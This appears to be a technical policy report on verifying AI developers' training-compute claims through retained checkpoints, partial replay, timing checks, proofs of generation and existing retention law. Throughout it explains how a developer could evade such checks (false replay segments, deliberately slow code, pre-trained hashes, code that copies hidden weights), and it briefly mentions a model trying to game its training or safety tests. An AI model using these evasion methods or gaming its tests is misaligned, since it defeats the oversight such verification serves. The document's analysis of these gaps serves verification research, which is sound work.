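Mixture-of-experts models also need more storage relative to their compute, because a checkpoint holds all the parameters, active or not. If only 40 billion of the example's 400 billion parameters were active, its checkpoints would stay the same size but training would cost a tenth as much. Five years of archive storage would then cost 6.5 percent as much as training, instead of 0.65 percent. Replay would also take less compute, so the best checkpoint interval with 59 checks would rise from about 320 steps to about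 1,000.

### Public archives

Some developers of smaller models already publish this kind of record, as EleutherAI did with its Pythia models in 2023. At 12 bytes per parameter, a full checkpoint of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model would take 144 gigabytes, 1/33 the size of the checkpoint in the example.

The public record of Gensyn's OPEN-1B run includes about 810 checkpoints. Outsiders can replay the run's steps exactly, which requires the optimizer state as well as the weights. At 12 bytes for each of the model's 1.6 billion parameters, the checkpoints would fill about 16 terabytes, and the training text would add another 1.6 terabytes. Standard storage for the checkpoints would cost about $310 a month.

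The example run's checkpoints would take nearly 300 times as much space. A company that can pay for the training can easily afford to store them, but distributing them to the public would be expensive. At $0.09 per gigabyte, one complete download would cost about $400,000, more than keeping the checkpoints in the archive for five years.

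## What the records establish about parameters, tokens and steps

A developer can use these records as evidence for each part of its compute claim. In the example run, the developer claims that it trained a dense model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens in 937,500 steps, using 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer kept all the training text and a full checkpoint every 1,000 steps, and published hashes of both during the run, a verifier can be almost certain of the number of parameters. It can also confirm the tokens and steps to within a margin that depends on how many segments it replays. Confirming that the developer did no other training is much harder.

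### Parameters

A checkpoint stores the weights in arrays, mostly matrices. To count the parameters, the verifier multiplies the dimensions of each array and adds up the results. A matrix with 16,384 rows and 16,384 columns, for example, contributes about 268 million parameters. This takes almost no computation, so the verifier can do it for all 938 checkpoints. The verifier should check them all because a developer could train a model with 800 billion parameters, cut it down to 400 billion at the end, and release only the smaller one.

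The total parameter count doesn't determine the computation per token, though. If the example model were a mixture-of-experts model with 40 billion active parameters, it would need only 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the threshold for the European presumption. A developer could therefore gain a lot by overstating how sparse its model is. A model can also send every token through the same layers twice, which doubles the computation without adding parameters.

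The verifier can answer both questions by replay, because it runs the declared program and can count the operations for each token. If the original run used more blocks per token than the developer declared, the declared program computes different gradients and the replay fails. Replaying one step is enough to check one architecture. The verifier replays the other sampled segments in case the developer changed the number of active blocks partway through.

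A developer that wants to overstate its compute could pad the checkpoint with arrays the model never uses. Replaying part of the training run also exposes this, because the unused arrays receive no gradient.

### Tokens

The stored batches give the token count directly, with 16 million tokens in each of 937,500 batches. The count includes every token the model processed, so text that it processed twice counts twice. The record should contain the tokens rather than just the text, because a different tokenizer would split the same text into a different number of tokens.

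Padding complicates the token count. When texts in a batch have different lengths, the software may fill the gaps with meaningless tokens, which the chips process although the model learns nothing from them. If a fifth of the positions are padding, the chips process 25 percent more tokens than the text contains. The company Prime Intellect avoided most of this waste when training a 32-billion-parameter model by packing several texts into one sequence (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025, *INTELLECT-2*). Replay can't show how much padding the original run used, because the weights come out essentially the same without it. An accounting rule therefore has to state whether padding counts, and the verifier may need other evidence of the amount.

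In the segments it replays, the verifier can confirm that the declared tokens and no others produced the change in the weights. The memorization test adds weaker evidence about skipped text in the other segments. Confidentiality doesn't have to prevent either check. A verifier of compute claims only needs to know that a developer used undeclared data, and the log in Liu and Sharma's scheme can show this while keeping the data private.

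### Steps

*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposed recomputing the training between selected checkpoints a year before Proof-of-Learning. Its record includes the number of steps from the start of training to each checkpoint. Replaying a segment checks that segment's part of the count, because the verifier repeats its 1,000 steps one by one. If every segment also starts from the weights and optimizer state with which the previous one ended, the counts add up to 937,500 steps for the whole run.

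The chain also has to begin with a seeded random start and end with the released model. Jaghouar and colleagues started from QwQ-32B, a model that had already gone through reinforcement learning, so even a flawless record of their own run would cover only the training they added.

In Su and colleagues' scheme, the parties fix the number of steps, the starting model, the dataset and the training rules before training begins. Both sides can then work out the schedule of batches in advance, and any extra steps the developer runs fall outside it. Developers of large runs often change their plans, so they would need to publish each change as they make it.

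Even with an unbroken chain of checkpoints, a different training history could lead to the same weights. Choi and colleagues therefore distinguish two requirements for a record. It is faithful if the declared data lead through the recorded checkpoints to the finished model, and unique if the developer can't find other data that would do the same. Replaying the training tests whether the record is faithful, but uniqueness depends on restricting the developer's choices beforehand, for instance by deriving the random seed from the data. Nobody has proved that any set of restrictions is sufficient.

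### What 59 passed replays leave open

Suppose the verifier replays 59 randomly chosen segments of the example run and all of them pass. If a false segment always fails, the verifier can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 5 percent of the segments are false, and so that at least 95 percent of the declared computation, or about 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, took place as described.

This is strong evidence that the developer hasn't overstated its compute by much, but it doesn't set an upper limit on the total. Up to 46 segments could still be false, and a single false segment could hide 10^25 FLOP, as much compute as 260 ordinary segments use. If only one segment were false, 59 random draws would miss it 94 percent of the time. Replaying the segments with the largest weight changes helps, but the verifier also needs a separate way to limit how much computation could be hidden.

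### Checking the clock

Hidden training takes time on the chips. If the developer sends the verifier a hash of each checkpoint as soon as it saves one, the verifier knows roughly when each segment ended. In the example run, a segment takes

6 × 400 billion × 16 million × 1,000 = 3.84 × 10^22 FLOP

or 100 minutes on the 16,000 chips. If two hashes arrive 200 minutes apart, the declared training explains only half of what the cluster could have done in that time. The cause may be harmless, since large runs often stop for hardware failures, and maintenance logs can support that explanation. But hiding 10^25 FLOP would take the whole cluster 18 days, so a run that should last 65 days would last 83.

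More generally, the verifier can calculate

unexplained compute = chips × peak speed × utilization × elapsed time − compute of the declared steps

This sets an upper limit, which replay does not. If every hash arrives on time, the 46 segments that might be false cover about 77 hours. At 40 percent utilization, the cluster can perform 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP in that time, or 5 percent of the declared total. That is far less than the European Commission's 30 percent margin.

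The calculation depends heavily on utilization. If the cluster could reach 55 percent, the declared steps would take only 73 minutes out of every 100. The developer could use the remaining time to train another model without delaying any hash. Over 65 days, the second model would receive 1.35 × 10^25 FLOP, enough by itself to trigger the European presumption.

A verifier can look for this by timing a replay on the same hardware. But the developer might have deliberately written a slow program, which would be just as slow in the replay. To detect that, the verifier needs a reliable estimate, for a given workload and cluster, of the best achievable utilization and of the power the chips should draw. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, lists this as an unsolved problem.

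Chips also perform operations that the 6ND estimate leaves out. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results from the forward pass and recomputes them during the backward pass. Repeating the entire forward pass raises the total from 6ND to 8ND, or 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP for the example run. Scher and Thiergart describe a case in which a developer declares 10^25 FLOP while its chips perform 1.5 × 10^25, and warn that a cheater could use such a gap for other work. Replay can't show whether the original run recomputed anything, because the weights are the same either way. The total also depends on whether a rule counts the operations the model requires or those the chips performed.

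Even with timestamps, a developer could also train the declared model in advance, then publish the hashes on a believable schedule while using the cluster for something else. The verifier could prevent this by sending a fresh random number at the start of each segment and requiring the developer to use it to order that segment's data. The developer then couldn't compute the segment before the number arrived.

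### Correct records and complete records

Everything so far helps establish that one run happened as the developer described it. Even a better record of that run can't show whether the developer ran anything else. Shavit suggests that companies voluntarily publish hashes of their training transcripts. He notes that this would show that the method works but wouldn't prove that those companies had trained no other models.

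Baker and colleagues also divide verification into declared and undeclared work. For declared work, a verifier needs to confirm that models and their outputs were produced as claimed and have the properties the rules require. For undeclared work, it needs to account for the use of every known data center and rule out hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips. Retained checkpoints and data directly help verify declared work, but they help with undeclared work only by accounting for how some of the chips were used.

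Scher and Thiergart call the rest of that explanation compute accounting. The developer adds up the uses of its chips that a verifier has confirmed and compares the total with the chips' capacity. If the remainder is too small for a forbidden run, the developer has shown that it did not do one on those chips. Suppose the developer of the example run owns 100,000 chips. The run occupied 16 percent of them for 65 days. The other 84,000 could have completed five more runs of the same size in that time, and even a perfect record of the declared run would not show how they were used.

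The developer could let the verifier replay samples of its other jobs, but this would take a lot of work and expose more confidential code. Scher and Thiergart see promise in showing that some chips could not have taken part in a large training run. The operator would connect chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and only slow links to the outside. Such a group can serve a finished model to users, because text takes up little bandwidth, but it can't exchange gradients with other groups quickly enough for ordinary large-scale training. The verifier doesn't have to know what the chips computed, so it needs neither recomputation nor utilization figures. The bandwidth limits would hinder some legitimate work, such as serving models that handle video, and better methods of training over slow connections could make them ineffective.

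Power meters and network sensors are less intrusive than replay but easier to evade. Scher and Thiergart think a developer could disguise training as ordinary use of a model by making it about 20 percent slower, a slowdown that a government could easily accept. They suggest recording the power use of approved jobs while an inspector reads the code, then investigating any later departure from that pattern.

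Baker and colleagues would combine technical checks with whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence. They judge that the last three could provide some assurance with little preparation, but that a cheater could probably get around the chip-based and sensor-based checks until research makes substantial progress. For a regulator that wants to act soon, asking the staff may be the best available way to check whether the records are complete.

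A verifier can't use training records to find chips it doesn't already know about. Finding them requires an inventory, such as the chip register Shavit proposes. He considers a register feasible because fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make suitable chips in 2023.

### Abandoned runs, other models and later training

A valid record may omit computation that helped produce the model it describes. The accounting rules determine whether that computation belongs in the compute claim, and each kind of omitted computation requires its own evidence.

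Developers usually make many trial runs before the main one. SciCheck deliberately leaves these out, and Nguyen and colleagues state that the scheme doesn't verify how a developer arrived at its blueprint. This is acceptable under rules that exclude failed experiments, as the European Commission's do, as long as the experiments really failed. If the developer continued from an abandoned run's weights, the main run wouldn't begin from a certified random start. But if it reused only text the abandoned model had written, the chain of checkpoints would look normal. The verifier would then need the cluster's job scheduler logs, which show how long each job ran and on how many chips, and an inventory to confirm that the logs cover every chip.

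A second model can also contribute as a teacher. In one common method, the new model learns to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next token. The loss then depends on those probabilities, so a replay fails without them, and the developer has to disclose that a teacher existed. If the teacher only wrote training text, a replay passes without revealing that there was a teacher.

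Generating that text can take a lot of compute, at about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token. If a dense teacher with one trillion parameters generated one trillion of the example run's tokens, the generation took 2 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 6 percent of the training compute. If the developer kept only one in ten of the generated texts, the generation took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, more than half the training compute. To check this, a verifier needs usage logs for the teacher and a record of all its outputs, including the rejected ones. If another company ran the teacher, the verifier would have to rely on that company's logs or invoices.

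The rules must also specify whether any of the teacher model's own training counts toward the new model. If none of it counts, distillation becomes an easy way to stay below a threshold, but counting all of it toward every model that learned from the same teacher would include the same computation many times.

Training may also continue after the record ends. Comparing hashes shows whether the model in use is the one at the end of the chain, but this has to be repeated for every update. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a protected part of the chip could hash the weights and code during use, for an inspector to compare with the hash from training. If the model has been fine-tuned since, the hashes will differ, and the developer needs to supply another record that starts where the first one stopped.

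### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. In each round of the INTELLECT-2 run, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 256 mathematics or programming problems. The training cluster then updated the model in eight steps of 512 answers each.

A verifier can replay these steps much like any others if it has the answers, their scores, and either the probabilities that the training software assigned to each token or the weights to recompute them. Jaghouar and colleagues calculated these probabilities separately on the training cluster because those from the software that generated the answers were numerically unstable.

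Jaghouar and colleagues report that generation used about 4.5 times as much compute as training, so replaying every update would check only about 18 percent of the total.

The ratio is surprisingly high because training on a token takes about three times as many operations as generating it, so the run would have had to generate about 13 tokens for every one it trained on. The reported figure may partly reflect the capacity of the chips that generated the answers, much of which sits idle during generation. Chip-hours and operation counts can therefore give very different totals in reinforcement learning, and a compute claim should state which one it uses.

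#### Proofs of generation

Volunteers around the world generated the answers for INTELLECT-2 on their own machines, so Prime Intellect needed to know that they had used the right model. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, describe the method it used:

1. While the model writes, the volunteer's machine reads out the numbers that the last layer produces, once every 32 tokens.
2. It picks the 128 largest of these numbers and encodes them, with their positions, in 258 bytes.
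3. The verifier feeds the finished text through its own copy of the model and extracts the same numbers.
4. It compares the two sets and accepts the text if the differences stay below preset limits.

The largest numbers are the least sensitive to rounding, so the method works even if the two machines have different chips. Checking can be up to 100 times faster than generation because the verifier already has the whole text and can process all the tokens at once. During generation, the model has to write one token after another, and the chip spends most of that time waiting for data from memory. Checking still takes about as many operations per token as generation, so checking 1 percent of the answers takes about 1 percent of the FLOP used to generate them all.

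Under one of the limits, the verifier rejects a text if more than 38 of the 128 numbers have different exponents, which give the numbers' rough size. In the tests, at most 28 exponents differed between machines that ran the model as claimed but used different chips or software. At least 125 differed when the volunteer's machine used a different model, and at least 67 when it added an undisclosed short instruction to praise tacos. The tests produced no false alarms and no missed cases.

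The method was also fast enough for real use. In the INTELLECT-2 run, producing the proofs slowed generation by about 1 percent, and checking a random sample of the submissions usually took less than a minute. The proofs take up about 8 bytes per token, or 8 terabytes for a trillion generated tokens, which is as much space as the tokens and their probabilities take up.

#### What the proofs leave open

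Ong and colleagues acknowledge that a cheater can let a small model write the text and then run the large model over it to produce the proof. This matters less than it seems for a compute claim, because the large model still has to process every token once, which takes about as many operations as generating the text would. It matters more if the text came from a large undeclared teacher. Jaghouar and colleagues therefore also check whether the declared model would plausibly have chosen the tokens. If another model wrote the text, many tokens have a probability close to zero under the declared one.

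Small changes to the weights are also hard to detect. The INTELLECT-2 run used a very low learning rate, so successive versions of the model probably differed little, and a proof may not show which version generated an answer. But all the versions have the same number of parameters, so mistaking one for another wouldn't change the compute total.

Discarded answers are a more serious problem. If all 16 answers to a problem receive the same score, the model can't learn which are better. The INTELLECT-2 software drops such groups and generates more until it has a full batch of groups with differing scores. The dropped answers take as much compute to generate as the others but have no effect on the weights. A developer could understate its compute by deleting them, and every proof for the remaining answers would still pass.

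Prime Intellect did not need to guard against this, because it trusted its own training cluster and was trying to catch volunteers who did too little work. A regulator faces a developer that controls both generation and training and may want to hide work. The regulator could require the developer to commit to every answer before scoring it. INTELLECT-2 assigned problems by a formula based on the machine's address, the step and the number of earlier submissions, which stopped volunteers from picking easy problems. The same rule would prevent a developer from secretly skipping problems, though the developer could still answer one problem several times and report only one attempt. If the random choices during generation also came from a fixed seed, and the software gave exactly repeatable results, every attempt would produce the same answer, so the developer would have no reason to retry.

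The verifier also needs the weights that generated each answer. The relay servers that distributed INTELLECT-2's weights kept only the last five versions, which was enough for checks that took a minute. For an audit months later, the developer has to keep every version or recreate the missing ones by replaying the updates from a full checkpoint. The volunteers in this run used weights at least two rounds old, so the record has to include the version that generated each answer.

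### The audit, claim by claim

The first five rows of the table cover the example run, and the rest cover the developer's wider activities and a later stage of reinforcement learning.

| Claim | Record needed | Test | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has 400 billion parameters | Array shapes in every checkpoint, hash of the released model | Add up the shapes, compare the hashes | Very small if the verifier has the released weights |
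| Every token uses all the parameters | Training program, a full checkpoint and the next batch | Replay a step and count the operations | Changes in segments that the verifier didn't replay |
| The model trained on 15 trillion tokens | All batches in order, with checkpoints | Count the tokens, replay random segments, test memorization in all segments | Extra tokens in other segments, padding |
| Training took 937,500 steps | Seed for the random start, unbroken chain of weights and optimizer states | Regenerate the start, check every link, replay random segments | Training hidden inside a false segment |
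| The cluster did no other work during the run | Prompt timestamps, number and type of chips | Compare the elapsed time with the declared computation | True utilization, recomputation, hashes of a run completed earlier |
| The developer did no other large run | Chip inventory, job logs, records of other workloads | Compute accounting, inspections, interviews | Unknown chips, disguised workloads |
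| The developer has counted all generated training text | All outputs, including rejected ones, and usage logs | Count the tokens, compare with the logs | Deleted outputs, text from other companies' models |
| The reinforcement-learning updates are genuine | Answers, scores, token probabilities and checkpoints | Replay the updates | The computation that generated the answers |
| The declared model generated the answers | All answers, proofs of generation, the weights that wrote each answer | Run a sample through the model and compare with the proofs | Discarded answers, text from a similar model |

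## Who has proposed or required that such records be kept

A verifier can replay part of a training run only if the developer still has the records. Developers have little reason to keep old checkpoints unless a contract, a law or a treaty requires it. Three policy papers published since 2023 describe arrangements that would require developers to keep training records or hand them over, but none gives a retention period. The EU's AI Act, the code that accompanies it and California's law set retention periods for documents about a model, but not for its checkpoints or training data.

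### A data trust, a registry and a treaty

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposed a public data trust, a national body that would collect training data from the internet and license it to commercial developers for a share of their revenue. Participating developers would promise to train only on the trust's data, and the trust would check this with Proof-of-Learning.

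Scher and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), examined how the United States and China could verify an agreement on AI. One of their options is a registry in which data center operators keep a full training transcript of every run. A year later, Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would have a coalition led by the two countries ban large training runs and monitor medium-sized ones through a technical body.

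| | Data trust (Chan and colleagues) | Registry (Scher and Thiergart) | Draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Checkpoints, optimizer state, list of the data behind each checkpoint | Checkpoints, data, settings, random seed | All code and data before the run, checkpoints on request |
| Holder | The trust gets an encrypted copy from the developer | Data center operator | Developer, under its government's responsibility |
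| Period | None given | None given | None in the articles on training and chip use |
| Who replays | The trust or a third party | An outside verifier | The technical body coordinates |
| Where | At the trust or the third party | A data center that both sides trust | Not fixed, but inspectors may not take data off the site |

Because the data trust already owns a copy of the training data, the developer only has to list which examples it used and in what order. The trust could also plant secret question-and-answer pairs in the data and later ask the finished model the questions. That test needs no checkpoints, but a developer could pass it even if it also trained on its own data. Chan and colleagues propose using replay to detect the additional data.

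Encryption stops protecting the checkpoints once they are in use, because the verifier has to decrypt the weights to replay the training steps. Chan and colleagues would keep the replay inside the trust or give it to a third party with a legal duty of secrecy. They also expect replay to be expensive, especially if the trust has many customers.

The draft treaty would forbid the example run, which uses 36 times the proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need prior approval. The developer would have to report all its training code and data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The technical body would also approve a set of small changes in advance, and the developer would report any of them it made.

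This gives the inspectors much of what Shavit wanted from early commitments. The treaty is weaker on checkpoints. The technical body can ask for them, but the draft doesn't say how often the developer must save one or how long it must keep it, so the developer may already have deleted a checkpoint when the body asks for it. The draft leaves the details of monitoring to an annex that nobody has written yet, and a retention rule would fit there.

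Such a rule would require little of developers. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and the same ratio of tokens to parameters as the example would have about 67 billion parameters. A full checkpoint would take up 0.8 terabytes, a sixth of the size of the example's checkpoint.

However, the treaty would require records of more kinds of computation than European rules count. It treats large searches for good training settings as training runs, while the European Commission leaves out failed experiments. It also counts operations "done", which seems to include those that chips repeat to save memory.

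Arms control offers a precedent for sharing technical records. Scher and colleagues point out that under the START I treaty, the two sides exchanged almost all the data their missiles transmitted during test flights. They also had to supply any playback equipment and formatting information the other side needed to read it. A training record likewise needs to include the software that produced its checkpoints, because the checkpoints are of little use for replay without it.

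### How soon the parts could be ready

Scher and Thiergart give rough estimates of how feasible each mechanism is and how long it would take to develop.

| Mechanism | Feasibility | Development time |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of training transcripts | High | Under 1 year |
| Starting weights from a verifiable random seed | High | Under 1 year |
| Re-running part of a training run | Medium | 1–5 years |
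| Logging of weights by individual chips | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Proof that no other transcript fits the logged weights | Medium | 1–3 years |
| Data center that both sides trust | Medium | 1–6 years |
| Inspectors who read the developer's code | Medium | 1–2 years |
| Network equipment that limits traffic between groups of chips | High | 1–2 years |

Developers could therefore start keeping records years before rival governments could agree on a place to replay them. Starting early helps because a verifier can replay old records in a new facility, but only if the checkpoints haven't been deleted. The table's estimates date from November 2024, before the DeepSeek and Gensyn reports on exactly repeatable training, so the technology for replay may now be closer than they suggest. The trusted data center depends more on politics and hardware security. MIRI's *Summary* of the paper, published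 in March 2026, still recommends logging chip activity for later audits and re-running a fraction of it on hardware that both sides trust.

Scher and Thiergart think logging weights is probably worth trying even on existing chips, whose security is weaker.

In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a large group led by Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative gives a similar timetable. Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states can't yet verify rules on what data centers compute, but could after five years of serious effort. One scheme calls for special-purpose verification devices in data centers and a separate, mutually verified data center for checks that keep each side's information private.

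Their estimate assumes difficult conditions, in which developers can spread training over many sites with little loss of efficiency, algorithms improve quickly, and the rules apply even to military and intelligence uses. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* also lists neutral data centers, built and guarded jointly, as a possible solution.

### The case for keeping training records

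Scher and Thiergart argue that replay can confirm practically any property of a training run, including the architecture, settings and data. The same records could therefore be used to check compliance with a compute limit now and with a more detailed rule later, such as one requiring a developer to follow an approved safety plan. Measurements of power or network traffic would help little in checking a rule of that kind.

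Replay should also keep working if developers change how they build AI, including in some ways that would make limits on network traffic ineffective. A verifier could still re-run a new kind of training from saved states, although the details would change.

Records could also help after an accident. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that if data centers with secure monitoring processors routinely recorded their activities, investigators could check claims about particular incidents, such as a claim that a model had tried to game its training or safety tests. A verifier could also match every publicly available model to a reported training run. A model with no match would point to unreported training, though the check would miss undeclared models that were never released.

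Secrecy is the main obstacle to replay, which requires the code, weights and data. Scher and Thiergart expect that in some futures these will be among a government's most sensitive secrets, comparable to the locations of its nuclear weapons. They suggest that on-site staff with little outside contact could partly make up for weak hardware security in a trusted data center.

Limiting what the verifier sees also creates a technical problem, because the developer supplies the program that the verifier runs. Baker and colleagues describe an attack in which the declared "training" code, instead of training, copies the next checkpoint's weights into the model from values hidden in the data. Every replay then produces the recorded weights, even if they came from a much larger, hidden run. To rule this out, the verifier has to examine the code and data as well as run them. Baker and colleagues suggest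 checking, for instance, that the code has the structure of ordinary gradient descent, and they list reliable tests for such tricks among the open research problems.

### The case for inspections, hardware and declared estimates

Other methods expose less of a developer's work. According to MIRI, inspectors could begin counting chips and installing cameras almost immediately if governments let them in. They would learn what equipment a developer has without seeing its models. But if the developer is allowed to train at all, a chip count doesn't show whether a run used 15 trillion tokens or 30 trillion.

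Sensors have a similar limit. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes tamper-detecting power meters and network monitors that could be added to existing data centers. It notes that these devices can't verify what happens inside the computation. They can reveal a gap between declared and actual activity, but a verifier needs other evidence to confirm the declared numbers.

Devices that intercept the traffic between servers would reveal more, but they would collect an enormous amount of data. At 100 gigabytes per second, a figure Baker and colleagues use, one device would collect the equivalent of a full checkpoint of the example model in 48 seconds. It would therefore have to keep random samples or analyze the data immediately. In their outline, the verifier then re-runs a sample of the small programs that the chips executed. This method stores traffic instead of checkpoints, but it still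 relies on partial replay.

Another design from the same paper would use secure chips to prevent developers from hiding records, a safeguard that ordinary checkpoint retention lacks. The chips would issue a signed certificate for each job and count the certificates issued. A developer that handed over 99 certificates when the count stood at 100 would have to explain the missing one.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews proposals to control training before it happens, by letting a run start only after every required party has signed it cryptographically. This would make a forbidden run difficult on the chips covered, whereas records only help to detect one afterwards. It requires chips that block unsigned work, and experts disagree widely about whether hardware can provide such guarantees between rival states. The UN board collected estimates for hardware-based verification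 that range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

Declared estimates are the easiest to introduce. The board suggests starting with self-reporting, tamper-resistant audit trails or both while better hardware is under development. It also describes a system in which a developer notifies a government before training a highly capable model, and the cloud company confirms the notification before supplying the chips. But the board says self-reporting doesn't remove the need for outside checks. Scher and Thiergart warn that a registry listing only the type and size of each job would not stop an operator from splitting one large job into several.

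These arguments matter less for a regulator that supervises companies in its own country. It can use courts, fines and access to staff, and MIRI acknowledges that some of the tools designed for rival states would be excessive for domestic use. The regulator could usually accept a declared estimate and replay part of the run only when it had doubts. This would still require the developer to have kept the checkpoints and data, but it would not require new chips.

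### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation, keep it up to date and supply it to the authorities on request. It exempts some open-source models that pose no systemic risk. Annex XI of the act specifies the contents, which include:

- the architecture and the number of parameters
- the type and origin of the training data, the number of data points, and how the provider obtained, selected and cleaned the data
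- the training time and the computing resources, for example as a number of floating-point operations

A provider therefore has to document nearly everything in a compute claim. But Annex XI requires information about the training data, not the data themselves, and it doesn't mention checkpoints. The Commission's guidelines on estimating compute don't require replay either.

The EU AI Act requires the European representative of a provider based outside the EU to keep a copy of the model's documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. Providers can also sign the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the act, and signatories are expected to keep earlier versions of their model documentation for the same period.

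If the developer of the example run followed these rules and deleted everything else, a regulator could still read years later that the run used 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. It could check whether the parameters, tokens and compute were consistent, but it couldn't replay any training steps. Keeping the checkpoints for the same ten years would cost about $650,000 at the archive price used earlier.

The Commission can also request additional information it needs to assess compliance and can evaluate a model itself, with access that may include source code. It could try to use these powers to obtain checkpoints that a provider still has, but its power to request records doesn't require providers to keep them.

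### What American state laws require

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. Developers may redact some information from these publications, for instance to protect trade secrets, but they must keep the unredacted information for five years. This retention rule doesn't cover records of the training run. Compute determines which models fall under the law, but SB 53 doesn't require developers to document how they calculated a model's compute, or to keep checkpoints or training data.

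The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would have required developers to record their safety tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the testing procedure, and to keep those records for as long as the model was in use, plus five years. The requirement covered tests of the finished model, not its training. New York later amended the act to bring it closer to California's law, so the June 2025 version is not a reliable guide to what developers must keep now.

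Illinois's SB 315 adds an annual independent audit, in which the auditor could ask for whatever training records the developer still had. But a duty to undergo an audit does not itself require a developer to save a checkpoint every thousand steps, for example. Unless the audit rules name checkpoints and training data, the developer may have deleted them before the audit.
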